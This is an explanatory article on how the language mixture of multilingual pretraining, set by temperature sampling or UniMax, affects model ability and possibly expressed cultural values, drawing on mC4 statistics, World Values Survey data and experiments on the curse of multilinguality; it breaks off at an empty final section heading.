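# Language proportions in multilingual pretraining and the cultural values of language models

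## What are language proportions, and what could they have to do with values?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, with very unequal amounts in different languages. A model's language mixture is each language's share of the text processed during training. Developers choose this mixture, and researchers first studied how the choice affects how well a model works in each language. More recently they have also asked whether it affects the values a model expresses in answer to moral or social questions, such as whether divorce is acceptable or how much religion matters in life.

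### How a model comes by its languages

Training has two main stages, the first of which is pretraining. The model begins as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, and is trained to predict text it cannot see from a collection called a corpus. After each prediction, the training program compares the result with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. The model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary.

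Google's multilingual model mT5 is a useful example because its paper, *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020), gives the make-up of the training corpus by language. The researchers hid 15% of the tokens in each passage, in runs of about three, and trained each version of the model to fill the gaps, using roughly a trillion tokens. Most present-day chatbots are trained to predict the next token instead, but in both cases, whatever the model picks up about Spanish grammar or people's opinions comes from regularities in the text. If most pages that mention divorce treat it as an ordinary event, the model becomes more likely to continue a text in a way that treats it as ordinary. This is the simplest reason to think the mix of languages could affect a model's values.

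The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example instructions with good answers, then reward the kinds of answers that human raters or other models score highly. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it directly affects how the model answers and what it declines to answer.

A small amount of later training can change a model's behavior considerably. mT5, which was pretrained on text in 101 languages, came before the modern form of post-training, and Xue and colleagues instead fine-tuned it (trained it further) on particular tasks. When they used only English examples and then asked it to copy answers from passages in other languages, it sometimes answered in English, giving "six years" where the Spanish passage had "seis años". Mixing a little multilingual text back into the training, one part in a hundred,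 cut the number of answers that did not occur in the passage by more than 70% in the two smallest versions. These language errors did not involve values, but they are a reason not to assume that everything a finished model does comes from its pretraining mixture.

### How unequal the raw material is

mT5 was pretrained on mC4, a corpus built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Xue and colleagues used all 71 monthly crawls then available because many languages are scarce online. They ran a program to guess each page's language and dropped pages where it was less than 70% confident. They also removed duplicate lines, pages containing words from a blocklist, and pages with fewer than three lines of 200 or more characters. Every language with at least 10,000 remaining pages went into the corpus, which totaled 6.6 billion pages and 6.3 trillion tokens. The selection of languages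 below illustrates the spread, with percentages calculated from the published page counts.

| Language | Pages (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,067 | 2,733 | 46% |
| Russian | 756 | 713 | 11% |
| Spanish | 416 | 433 | 6.3% |
| Chinese | 55 | 39 | 0.8% |
| Arabic | 53 | 57 | 0.8% |
| Hindi | 19 | 24 | 0.3% |
| Icelandic | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.03% |
| Swahili | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02% |
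| Yoruba | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0008% |

mC4 has about 60,000 pages in English for every page in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many pages it has. Fewer than half a million people speak Icelandic, yet it has twice as many pages as Swahili. Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, has a fifth as many pages as Dutch. Researchers call languages high-resource or low-resource based only on how much text is available in them.

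The counts also depend on how the corpus was filtered. mC4 has more pages in Czech than in Chinese, and its length filter may be part of the reason. In Chinese, 200 characters convey far more than they do in Czech, so fewer Chinese pages have lines long enough to pass. The ranking of languages also depends on the unit. Dutch has more pages than Japanese, 96 million to 87 million, but Japanese has more than twice as many tokens. A figure for the percentage of a corpus that is English is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the unit, such as pages or tokens.

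The mixture a model trains on can also differ from the corpus, because developers can sample small languages more often than their size would warrant and large ones less. Xue and colleagues did this with a formula that cut English from 46% of the pages to under 6% of mT5's training mixture. They describe the decision as a zero-sum game. If a model trains on the same few Yoruba pages too often, it may memorize them and learn little that carries over to new text, but if it trains on too little English, it will learn English less well than it could have.

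### What a cultural value is, and how surveys measure one

Social scientists do not agree on how to define a value. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study that put survey questions to ten language models, summarizes what definitions in the literature have in common: values concern what people find important in life and what they consider right or wrong, they guide action, and they often come with strong feelings. A cultural value belongs to a group and cannot be observed directly, so researchers infer it by asking many individuals and aggregating their answers. In practice, the group is nearly always a country.

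The most common measure is the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies in seven rounds, or waves. The seventh ran from 2017 to 2022, and according to the EUI's *World Values Survey* page, data collection for an eighth began in January 2024. In the earlier waves, according to the survey association's brochure *Values Change the World*, local organizations interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face, using a core questionnaire in the local language and random sampling where possible. In the wave 7 questionnaire, respondents rate the importance of family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion. They pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home from a list of eleven, which includes independence, obedience, imagination and religious faith. They also say which groups they would not want as neighbors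 and whether they think men make better political leaders than women. Interviewers must read every question exactly as written and may not explain it.

In one set of questions, respondents rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries and counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". The share of respondents who considered divorce justifiable ranges from 5% in Nigeria to 79% in Sweden.

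Hundreds of such answers per country are hard to compare, so Ronald Inglehart, the survey's founder, and the political scientist Christian Welzel reduced them to two dimensions and plotted countries on a chart called the Inglehart-Welzel map. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Societies near the traditional end give religion a large role, stress deference to authority and the tie between parent and child, take strong pride in the nation, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values on the right, which include tolerance of foreigners and gay people, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions. According to the brochure, the two axes together account for more than 70%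 of the variation between countries on the key questions.

World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries' relative positions have been very stable since the early 1980s, while populations that grow richer and better educated tend to move toward the upper right. It calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a value judgment that readers need not accept to use the map. If a language model's answers fall in the upper right, they are closer to the answers of people in some countries than in others, but the map cannot show that this makes them better.

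The other instrument that appears often in this research comes from opinion surveys that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, ran for IBM from 1965 in more than 70 of its national subsidiaries. According to the Geert Hofstede online exhibition, he later analyzed some 117,000 questionnaires and found the clearest pattern in the country averages. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but ranking either group by country gave the same order. He grouped questions whose country averages rose and fell together into dimensions, and found four. A fifth came from work with the psychologist Michael Harris Bond, and a sixth from Michael Minkov's analysis of WVS data, so the two instruments are not fully independent.

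| Dimension | What it describes | A question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | How far less powerful people accept and expect inequality of power | How important is a superior you can respect? |
| Individualism | How far people feel independent of larger groups | How important is interesting work? |
| Masculinity | How far a society prizes toughness and winning | How important is recognition for good performance? |
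| Uncertainty avoidance | Anxiety about the unknown and the wish for fixed habits | How is your health these days? |
| Long-term orientation | Preparing for a changing future, against taking the past as a guide | How important is thrift? |
| Indulgence | Freedom to enjoy life, against duty as the normal state | Are you a happy person? |

One company's staff do not represent a nation, but the sample did compare people in different countries who held similar jobs under the same employer. Several of the questions are not about values in the ordinary sense. A question about health makes sense for a person but very little for a language model, which is one of several difficulties with giving human surveys to language models. Hofstede was modest about the scores. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on his website, describes the world maps of each dimension as rough "climate maps", with a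 good deal of variation within each country.

### Knowledge is not value, and language is not culture

Cultural knowledge includes facts such as what people in Iran put on the table at Nowruz, the Persian new year. A model can get these right or wrong, and more Persian text in the mixture would plausibly help. Whether divorce is justifiable is a question of values, and no reference work contains the correct answer. Knowledge about values falls between the two. A model may accurately report that few Nigerians consider divorce justifiable, yet answer "of course it is" when a user asks the question without naming a country. A model's default values are the answers it gives when the query names no country or culture, and a test of cultural knowledge does not measure them.

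Countries that share a language can also differ widely in their values. Among four countries where most people speak English, the share of people who consider divorce justifiable is 38% in the United States, 49% in Canada, 61% in Australia and 63% in the United Kingdom, according to King's College London. Timing may explain some of the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom, because the American interviews took place five years earlier and British attitudes have changed quickly (the figure for Great Britain was 18% in 1981). But the Australian interviews came only a year after the American ones. The share is 5% in Nigeria and 18% in the Philippines, where English is an official language but most people grow up speaking another one. Spanish-speaking countries differ too, with 30% of Mexicans and 58% of Spaniards considering divorce justifiable.

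So English speakers do not share a single set of values on which a model could converge. "Western values" is not very precise either, since on this question the United States is close to Russia (36%) and Italy (40%), some way from Britain and very far from Sweden. Views differ even within a country. In the United Kingdom, the figure is 48% in Northern Ireland and 67% in Scotland. *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo* (2026), an analysis of 84,337 WVS respondents in 63 countries and territories, found that acceptance of divorce also varies with education, employment, sex, age, marital status and place of residence.

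The mC4 counts sort pages only by language. The English half of the corpus could include Lagos newspapers and Indian court judgments as well as American blogs, and the counts don't show how much of each it contains. Studies of models still usually pair each language with one country, because the surveys are organized by country. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, for example, pairs Arabic with Egypt and English with the United States, but acknowledges that such pairing is often problematic.

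### Three claims

Public discussion of language models tends to merge three separate claims. The ability claim is that the mix of languages in the training data determines how well a model works in each language. The default-values claim is that a mostly English mix gives a model Western default values. The query-language claim is that the language of a question changes the values a model expresses in its answer. Merged, they become the argument that models are trained mostly on English, therefore work best in English, and therefore have American opinions, which a user could escape by writing in another language.

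If only the ability claim is true, a model is fluent in English and clumsy in Yoruba because of its pretraining text, but it could still have any values. English text contains most positions people hold on divorce, and post-training could move the model to any of them, or to a noncommittal middle, equally in every language.

The default-values claim could also be true on its own. Training in one language can improve performance in another (this is called transfer), so a large enough model might become about equally capable in all its languages even if its training mixture were very uneven. But it would still have learned about marriage, work and religion mainly from English pages. It might then write flawless Arabic and Swedish and give the same Western answer in both.

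The query-language claim doesn't require English to dominate the training data. A model could be trained on equal amounts of Arabic and Swedish text and be equally skilled in both. If Arabic pages discuss divorce differently from Swedish ones, a question in Arabic may still produce continuations typical of Arabic pages. But answers that change with the language may not move toward the values of the people who speak it. For example, a model with a poor grasp of Yoruba might answer differently in Yoruba simply because it misinterprets the question.

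The default-values claim has two parts, that a Western skew exists and that the mixture causes it, and they need different evidence. Surveying finished models can establish the skew but not its cause, because the models differ in mixture, size, post-training and maker all at once. *LLMs and Cultural Values* mentions two possible sources, the predominance of certain values in the training data and fine-tuning by companies based in the United States, and leaves open which is responsible. Separating these influences requires training models that differ in their language mixture and as little else as possible, then asking them all the same questions.

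## How does temperature-based sampling set each language's share?

Developers of many multilingual models use the same formula to decide how often training draws on each language's text. One adjustable number in the formula controls how strongly it favors small languages. *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) calls this the standard approach and tests where it fails.

### The formula

Let p(l) be language l's share of the corpus, counted in pages, sentences or characters. Training draws on language l with probability q(l), where

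q(l) = p(l)^α / Σ p(k)^α

The sum runs over every language k in the corpus. It only makes the shares add up to 1, so the formula often appears as q(l) ∝ p(l)^α. The power α is the sampling exponent. Some researchers write it as 1/τ and call τ the temperature, so α = 0.2 and τ = 5 are the same setting. A higher temperature gives a more even mixture.

With α = 1, the mixture has the same proportions as the corpus. With α = 0, every p(l)^α equals 1 and all languages get the same share, however little text they have. Values in between narrow the gaps but keep the ranking. The effect is easiest to see in the ratio between two languages, because the sum cancels out:

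q(a) / q(b) = (p(a) / p(b))^α

If one language has 10,000 times as much text as another, training draws on it 100 times as often at α = 0.5 and 10 times as often at α = 0.25. Small gaps shrink much less. At α = 0.5, training still draws on a language with twice as much text as another 1.4 times as often.

In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) applied the formula to their model XLM. At each training step, they picked one language at random, with probability q(l), and filled the whole batch with sentences in that language. Over many thousands of steps, the languages come up in the intended proportions.

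The formula depends only on the amount of text in each language. It does not account for the number of speakers, the quality of the pages, or whether a model could also learn from a large related language, such as Hindi for Nepali.

### What it does to mC4

For mT5, Xue and colleagues set α to 0.3 and measured each language's size in pages. English has 3,067 million pages and Swahili about 1 million. Raising 3,067 to the power 0.3 gives about 11, so English should get about 11 times Swahili's share of training examples. This matches the published shares, which are 5.67% for English and 0.50% for Swahili. The ratio of English to Yoruba falls from about 60,000 to 1 in the corpus to 28 to 1 in training.

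Only seven languages lose share: English, Russian, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. Together they have 81% of the pages and 23% of the training examples. The other 94 languages gain share, though Polish gains only slightly while Yoruba's share grows more than 200-fold.

The next table shows how the languages' shares change with α. Xue and colleagues published the shares for α = 0.3, and the other rows apply the formula to their page counts. The last column assumes a training run of a trillion tokens, about the length of mT5's.

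| α | τ | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Passes over the Yoruba text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 0.015% | 0.0008% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 25% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.7% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3% | 0.66% | 0.36% | 70 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 190 |

A language's share of the training tokens and the amount of text available in it determine the number of epochs, or full passes over that text. At α = 0.3, English receives 57 billion of the trillion training tokens. The corpus has 2,733 billion English tokens, so training covers about 0.02 epochs. Swahili has 1 billion tokens in the corpus and receives 5 billion, which is five epochs. Yoruba has 0.05 billion and receives 2 billion, which is 40 epochs.

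English's 46% share of the mT5 corpus overstates its weight in training eightfold. This difference matters for the claim that English-dominant training gives models Western values.

### How developers chose the exponent

Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT), released in 2018 and trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, used an exponent of 0.7. This mild correction was meant to give small languages more weight without running thousands of epochs over a tiny Wikipedia.

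Lample and Conneau sampled text for XLM with an exponent of 0.5 when building the vocabulary and 0.7 when training the model. Later summaries often give only one of these values. For example, Chung and colleagues list XLM at a temperature of 2, which corresponds to the vocabulary exponent of 0.5.

In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of temperature matters in machine translation. They trained single models to translate between English and 102 other languages, using 25 billion sentence pairs. The largest languages had up to 2 billion pairs each and the smallest had tens of thousands. The researchers compared temperatures of 1, 5 and 100, where 100 gives languages nearly equal shares. The table gives their results for translation out of English in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a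 translation's wording matches a human one.

| Model | 25 largest languages | 52 in the middle | 25 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each pair | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| One shared model, τ = 1 | 28.63 | 15.11 | 6.24 |
| One shared model, τ = 5 | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| One shared model, τ = 100 | 27.20 | 16.84 | 12.87 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowers scores for the large languages by 0.6 points and doubles them for the small ones. Raising it further to 100 lowers scores for the large languages by another 0.8 points, while the small ones gain almost nothing. This is the best argument for an intermediate setting. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019) also used a temperature of 5. Separate models still did better than any shared model on the large languages, at least partly because a model that covers so many languages has limited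 capacity.

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained versions of a 100-language model on Wikipedia with different sampling exponents. Higher exponents raised the average score for English and French but lowered it for Swahili and Urdu. The team judged 0.3 best overall and reported using it for their main model, XLM-R.

XLM-R seems to have been trained with an exponent of 0.7, although its original paper gave 0.3. The higher figure comes from the appendix of *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), which describes a retraining of XLM-R with advice from one of the original developers. If that figure is correct, the Wikipedia experiment is unaffected, but XLM-R's strong results are not evidence for 0.3, and its mixture favored large languages more than most later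 papers assume.

Conneau and colleagues also adjusted the balance of XLM-R's training data before sampling, taking English text from one crawl of the web and text in every other language from twelve. The mixture depends on both the exponent α and the corpus it is applied to, so two models with the same α can have quite different shares of English.

Xue and colleagues tried sampling exponents of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on the 1.2-billion-parameter version of mT5. Their main test was XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned each model on English examples only and tested it in 15 languages. Average accuracy was 81.1% at 0.3 and 80.7% at both other settings.

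Scores for individual languages changed more than the averages. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the Russian score from 81.5% to 82.8% but reduced Swahili from 75.4% to 70.6% and Urdu from 73.5% to 71.7%. English stayed at 89.4%, although its share of training rose from about 6% to about 25%, possibly in part because fine-tuning was in English, which would help English at any setting. Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 raised Urdu by 0.4 points and did not change Swahili.

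On XQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, the pattern is less consistent. Russian, which should have gained from the higher exponent, scored 74.7 at 0.3, 73.1 at 0.7 and 70.7 at 0.2. Some of these differences are probably noise. The choice of 0.3 also reflects which languages the tests include. XNLI has two low-resource languages out of 15, XQuAD has none, and neither includes a language with as little data as Yoruba. A benchmark with more low-resource languages might have favored another value.

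### The same rule builds the vocabulary

Before pretraining, developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. An algorithm fills its fixed-size vocabulary with character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. Languages that are rare in the sample get few entries, so their words break into many short pieces, in the worst case single characters. To prevent this, Lample and Conneau sampled the text with an exponent of 0.5. Xue and colleagues built mT5's 250,000-token vocabulary with the same language sampling rates they used to train the model.

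Chung and colleagues measured the effect by building separate vocabularies from the same corpus. At a temperature of 1, 67% of the tokens were in Latin script and 0.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. At 3.33, the figures were 54% and 2.2%. They warn against choosing the vocabulary and the mixture independently, because a vocabulary built mostly from Chinese would work badly for a model trained mostly on English.

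In the translation experiments, the sampling temperature mattered less for the vocabulary than for the training text. Arivazhagan and colleagues held the training temperature at 5 and built the vocabulary at 1, 5 or 100. Average scores for translation out of English changed by at most about 0.2 points, whereas changing the training temperature moved scores for the smallest languages by more than 6 points. But when the vocabulary came from unadjusted data, sentences in low-resource languages were split into many more tokens. Longer sequences take more compute to process, and a given number of tokens covers less text.

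### Repetition and overfitting

The formula can raise Yoruba's share only by repeating the same pages, about 50,000 of them in mC4. This is a serious limit for a study of values, since 40 passes over those pages give more weight to the opinions in them without adding new ones.

Sampling with a low exponent gives extra weight to small languages, where mislabeled pages can make up much of the text. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of web corpora in which only 40% of the documents labeled Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language. When Chung and colleagues required the language-identification program to be 95% confident, instead of the 70% used for mT5, they lost 6% of all documents but 86% of those labeled Welsh and 85% of those labeled Sindhi.

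Too many passes can also lead a model to memorize the text, which researchers call overfitting. They detect it by measuring the model's prediction error, or loss, on text held out of training. If this loss starts to rise as training continues, the model is memorizing. Heavy repetition also makes a model more likely to reproduce private material from its training text, and it uses computation that could have gone to new pages.

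The calculation above gives 40 passes for Yoruba, while Chung and colleagues put the number at over 100 for the smallest languages, with mT5's temperature and budget. They counted characters and assumed four per token. By their count, English has 9.7 trillion characters, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba, which leaves Yoruba with about 0.1 billion. At four characters each, the 0.05 billion Yoruba tokens in mT5's statistics would come to 0.2 billion characters, twice as many. The stricter language filter may have removed the difference, or Yoruba tokens may average fewer than four characters, which would make the converted figure too high. Halving the amount of Yoruba text raises the 40 passes to nearly 80, and differences in how the two teams counted the budget may explain some of the rest.

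To see whether this does harm, they trained models of 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters at a temperature of 3.33, with an eighth of mT5's training budget. By their count, the models still went through the text in the smallest languages a dozen or more times. The loss on held-out Yoruba text showed no clear overfitting in the smallest model, slight overfitting in the middle one and obvious overfitting in the largest. When they trained the smallest model on four times as much text, it also began to overfit after about 300,000 of a million steps.

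Larger models can memorize more, so a setting that works in a small experiment can fail in the full-sized model. The earlier tests of α by Conneau et al. and Xue et al. used models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer. Their benchmarks also left out the smallest languages, where overfitting would have appeared first.

Sampling in proportion to the corpus, which means a temperature of 1, avoids the repetition but leaves the model much weaker in small languages. The loss on Yoruba stayed far above the loss on English, and making the model larger did little to close the gap. Repetition may also harm performance in other languages. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and others in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times hurt performance as much as halving the size of the model. If that carries over to multilingual training, too many passes over Yoruba could make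 a model worse in English as well.

### UniMax: equal shares with a cap

Chung and colleagues propose an alternative, UniMax, which gives every language the same share unless a language has too little text. The developer fixes a total budget and a cap, N, on the number of epochs for any language.

1. Sort the languages from the smallest corpus to the largest.
2. Take the smallest, and divide the remaining budget by the number of languages still waiting, including this one. The result is an equal share.
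3. If an equal share would mean more than N passes over the language's text, give the language exactly N passes. Otherwise give it the equal share.
4. Subtract that amount from the budget and go on to the next language.
5. When every language has its amount, divide each amount by the total to get the sampling shares.

Budget that a small language cannot use goes to the larger ones. Once a language can take an equal share without reaching the cap, that language and all larger ones get the same amount.

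Suppose three languages have 1, 20 and 500 units of text, the budget is 100 units and the cap is four epochs. An equal share would be about 33 units, which would take 33 passes over the first language's text, so it gets only 4 units. The other two languages split the remaining 96 equally. Each gets 48, which is below the second language's cap of 80.

| Corpus size | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.3 | Share at α = 0.48 | Share under UniMax |
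|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.2% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 units | 4% | 25% | 17% | 48% |
| 500 units | 96% | 65% | 79% | 48% |

At α = 0.3, training would pass over the smallest corpus ten times. Raising the exponent to 0.48 reduces that to four, but it also raises the largest language's share to 79% and lowers the middle one's to 17%, although the middle language has text to spare (see the 0.48 column). Because one exponent controls the whole distribution, a developer who raises it to limit repetition of the smallest corpus also gives the largest language more. UniMax controls repetition and the largest language's share separately.

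On a real corpus, UniMax mainly benefits mid-sized languages. Chung and colleagues prepared an updated mC4 and calculated each language's share for a full-length run in which no text repeats. Under UniMax, the 21 largest languages, from English down to Greek, each get 3.22%. Temperature sampling at 3.33 would give English 5.75% and Greek 1.54%. Swahili gets 0.09% and Yoruba 0.01% under UniMax, compared with 0.51% and 0.24% under temperature sampling. The smallest languages therefore get much less training under UniMax, although the paper's subtitle describes the method as "fairer".

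UniMax shares also depend on the length of the run. With an eighth of the budget, fewer languages reach the cap, and Swahili's share rises to 0.72%. A short run therefore has a more even mixture than a long one. The exponent formula gives the same shares at any run length, and only the number of passes changes.

The fixed shares also make UniMax less sensitive to errors in building the corpus. Chung and colleagues found that mC4's banned-word lists included Chinese terms that also occur inside harmless words. Correcting the lists more than doubled the Chinese part of the corpus. Such a change raises a language's share of training under the exponent formula, but leaves it unchanged under UniMax if the language was already below its cap.

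The UniMax paper compared the methods on TyDi QA, a question-answering test in nine languages with questions written by native speakers. For the largest model, the published per-language scores average 83.3 at a temperature of 1, 83.9 at 3.33 and 84.4 with UniMax. For the smallest, the averages are 80.1, 81.7 and 82.2. (The paper's table seems to have swapped two of its averages.) UniMax also scored highest on translation at every model size. On XNLI, after fine-tuning on translated examples, the two larger models did equally well with UniMax and with a temperature of 3.33.

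UniMax improves only slightly on a well-chosen exponent, by about half a point on the test that shows the gain best. English scores fell surprisingly little when English's share of the training text was cut. In the largest model, English scored 79.1 at a temperature of 1, where it made up 47.7% of the text, and 78.1 with UniMax, where it made up about 1%. Chung and colleagues attribute the small difference to transfer from other languages. Swahili, in the same model, scored 85.2 at a temperature of 1, 86.2 at 3.33 and 86.6 with UniMax.

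The best value for the cap is uncertain. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the average was 82.2 with one pass allowed, 81.5 with five and 81.8 with ten. These differences are small and show no clear trend, and the researchers note that in a long enough run, a cap of one leaves almost nothing for the smallest languages. They also trained a full set of models, called umT5, on a trillion tokens with UniMax. These models beat mT5 on most tests, though not on TyDi QA at 3.7 billion parameters. In a separate comparison, updating the corpus raised the XNLI score by only 0.1 points, so most of the improvement on XNLI probably comes from the sampling.

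### Shares that change during training

The mixture can change during training. *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes models whose temperature rose from 1 to 5 over the first five epochs and then stayed there. Compared with a constant temperature of 5, this improved translation for large languages such as French and German, and for Turkish, one of the small ones. *mmBERT* (2025) goes further, adding more than 1,700 low-resource languages only in the short final phase of training. A single percentage per language doesn't fully describe such mixtures, because when a model was trained on a language may matter as well as how much.

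### Equal by language or by speaker

Both methods balance by language, so an even mixture gives Icelandic the same weight as Hindi, which has about a thousand times as many speakers. Chung and colleagues raise this as an open question and compare each language's share of mT5's training with its native speakers' share of the world's population. The training share ranges from one-seventh of the population share to more than 900 times it, even leaving out Latin and Esperanto, which have few or no native speakers. European languages tend to have higher ratios. The five most underrepresented languages are Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, each with at least 50 million native speakers. Yoruba is among them even though sampling at α = 0.3 raises its training share to more than 200 times its share of the corpus.

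## Does adding languages make a model worse at each of them?

Sampling divides a limited amount of training among a model's languages, so each added language leaves less training for the others. It also has to share their parameters. While developing XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages beyond a certain number made a model worse at all of them, and they named this the curse of multilinguality. Later studies disagree about how serious the curse is, largely because they hold different things constant when they add languages.

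### The experiments behind the name

Conneau and colleagues pretrained models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages. The first seven were English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, and every larger set included them. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in both high-resource and low-resource languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

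Two opposing effects could produce this rise and fall. One is transfer. A model that has learned Hindi grammar, for instance, already has most of what it needs for Urdu grammar. The other is capacity dilution. The model has a fixed number of parameters, so adding languages leaves fewer for each. Each language also gets fewer entries in the vocabulary.

To test the capacity explanation, Conneau and colleagues widened the network as they added languages. They represented each token with 768 numbers in the 7-language model, 960 in the 30-language model and 1,152 in the 100-language model. The 30-language model then matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still did worse. They attribute this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 entries. In a separate test with 100 languages, average accuracy was 2.8 points higher with a vocabulary of 256,000 entries than with one of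 32,000, even though they shrank the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant.

They also compared a seven-language model with seven single-language models, all pretrained on Wikipedia. Each single-language model learned the XNLI task from examples in its own language, machine-translated where necessary.

| XNLI accuracy (%) | English | German | Swahili | Urdu | Average of all seven |
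|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 84.5 | 80.0 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 73.4 |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on English | 82.3 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on all seven | 84.6 | 80.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

When fine-tuned on English examples only, the shared model scored 5 points lower than the separate model in German and 5 points higher in Urdu. When fine-tuned on examples in all seven languages, it did at least as well as the separate models in every language. But it then had seven times as many examples to learn from, so the improvement may come more from fine-tuning than from pretraining.

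Model size matters too. Xue and colleagues compared mT5 with T5, an English-only model with nearly the same design, on SQuAD, an English test of finding answers in a passage. mT5 trailed by 2.5 points at the two smallest sizes, but by only 0.5 to 0.8 at the three largest. They suggest that, past some size, a model may have enough capacity to learn 101 languages without significant interference, which is the harm that training on one language does to performance in another. But the largest models scored around 96 out of 100, which leaves little room for a gap. The comparison also can't isolate interference, because T5 trained on about a trillion English tokens and mT5 on about 57 billion.

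### Interference or too little text?

The XLM-R experiments have a similar problem. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the 100-language model saw much less text in each language, which alone could explain the fall in accuracy.

Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, separated the two explanations, less training per language and interference between languages. They first trained conventional models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages for 125,000 steps each. They then trained the models with more languages for longer, up to 269,000 steps, so that every model saw the same number of examples in each of the original 13. All the models used the same vocabulary. Performance still fell as they added languages, so interference does occur, at least in models with about 270 million parameters.

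Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger set of controlled experiments in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, with more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. Each multilingual model had one target language. They kept the amount of text in that language fixed and added text from ten others. They also used the same tokenizer for the target language in every model, which ruled out vocabulary dilution.

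They expressed each multilingual model's performance as the number of tokens of the target language alone that would have produced an equally good model. They calculated this number by using single-language models trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens to estimate how prediction improves with more text in each language.

For a language with only 1 million tokens, adding text in similar languages helped as much as up to 33% more text in that language, and adding text in dissimilar languages helped as much as up to 22% more. For a language with 10 million tokens, adding a lot of text in other languages hurt all but the largest models. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of its own text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

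Even in the best case, adding 100 million tokens in other languages improved a model's performance in a language only as much as adding about 330,000 tokens in that language, which is the length of a few books. Where someone can still collect that much more text in the language, doing so may be the better use of effort.

The largest of these models had 45 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest version of mT5. Since larger models gained more and lost less, the 63% figure probably overstates the harm in a model of ordinary size. The overall pattern is more likely to hold in larger models, with other languages helping most when a language has little text of its own and hurting when it has so much text that the model is already short of capacity.

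### Giving each language its own parameters

If languages interfere because they share parameters, separating some of the parameters should help. Pfeiffer and colleagues built X-MOD, a model with a small module for each language in every layer. Swahili text, for example, passes through the Swahili modules and the rest of the network, which all languages share. The comparison model had the same design but only one set of modules, which all languages shared.

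The modular model's performance held steady or improved slightly as the number of languages grew. With 60 languages, it averaged 73.5% on XNLI, against 72.5% for the shared model, and in Swahili it led by almost 5 points. It used no more parameters than the shared model on any one sentence, but it stored more than twice as many in total, about 690 million. This fits the explanation that capacity is the limit.

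Adding such modules after pretraining did not work. The results followed those of the shared model, perhaps because interference between languages had already weakened it. But a model pretrained with modules could learn a new language later by training only a new module and vocabulary while the shared parameters stayed frozen. On XNLI, the new language did as well as if it had been included from the start.

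In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues went further and trained separate models. They made eight copies of a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each further on two languages. After training on 21 billion tokens in total, the copies predicted text better in all 16 languages than a single model trained further on the same amount. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.77 for the copies and 12.68 for the single model.

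When Blevins and colleagues gave each language its own copy of the model, 15 of the 16 languages did worse than when two languages shared a copy. The exception was Swahili, which the automatic grouping had paired with Vietnamese, a very distant language. The paired copies' advantage over the single model was less clear on tasks than in text prediction. On XNLI without worked examples, the paired copies scored 44.2% and the single model 44.3%. The eight copies also take eight times the storage.

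### What another language costs

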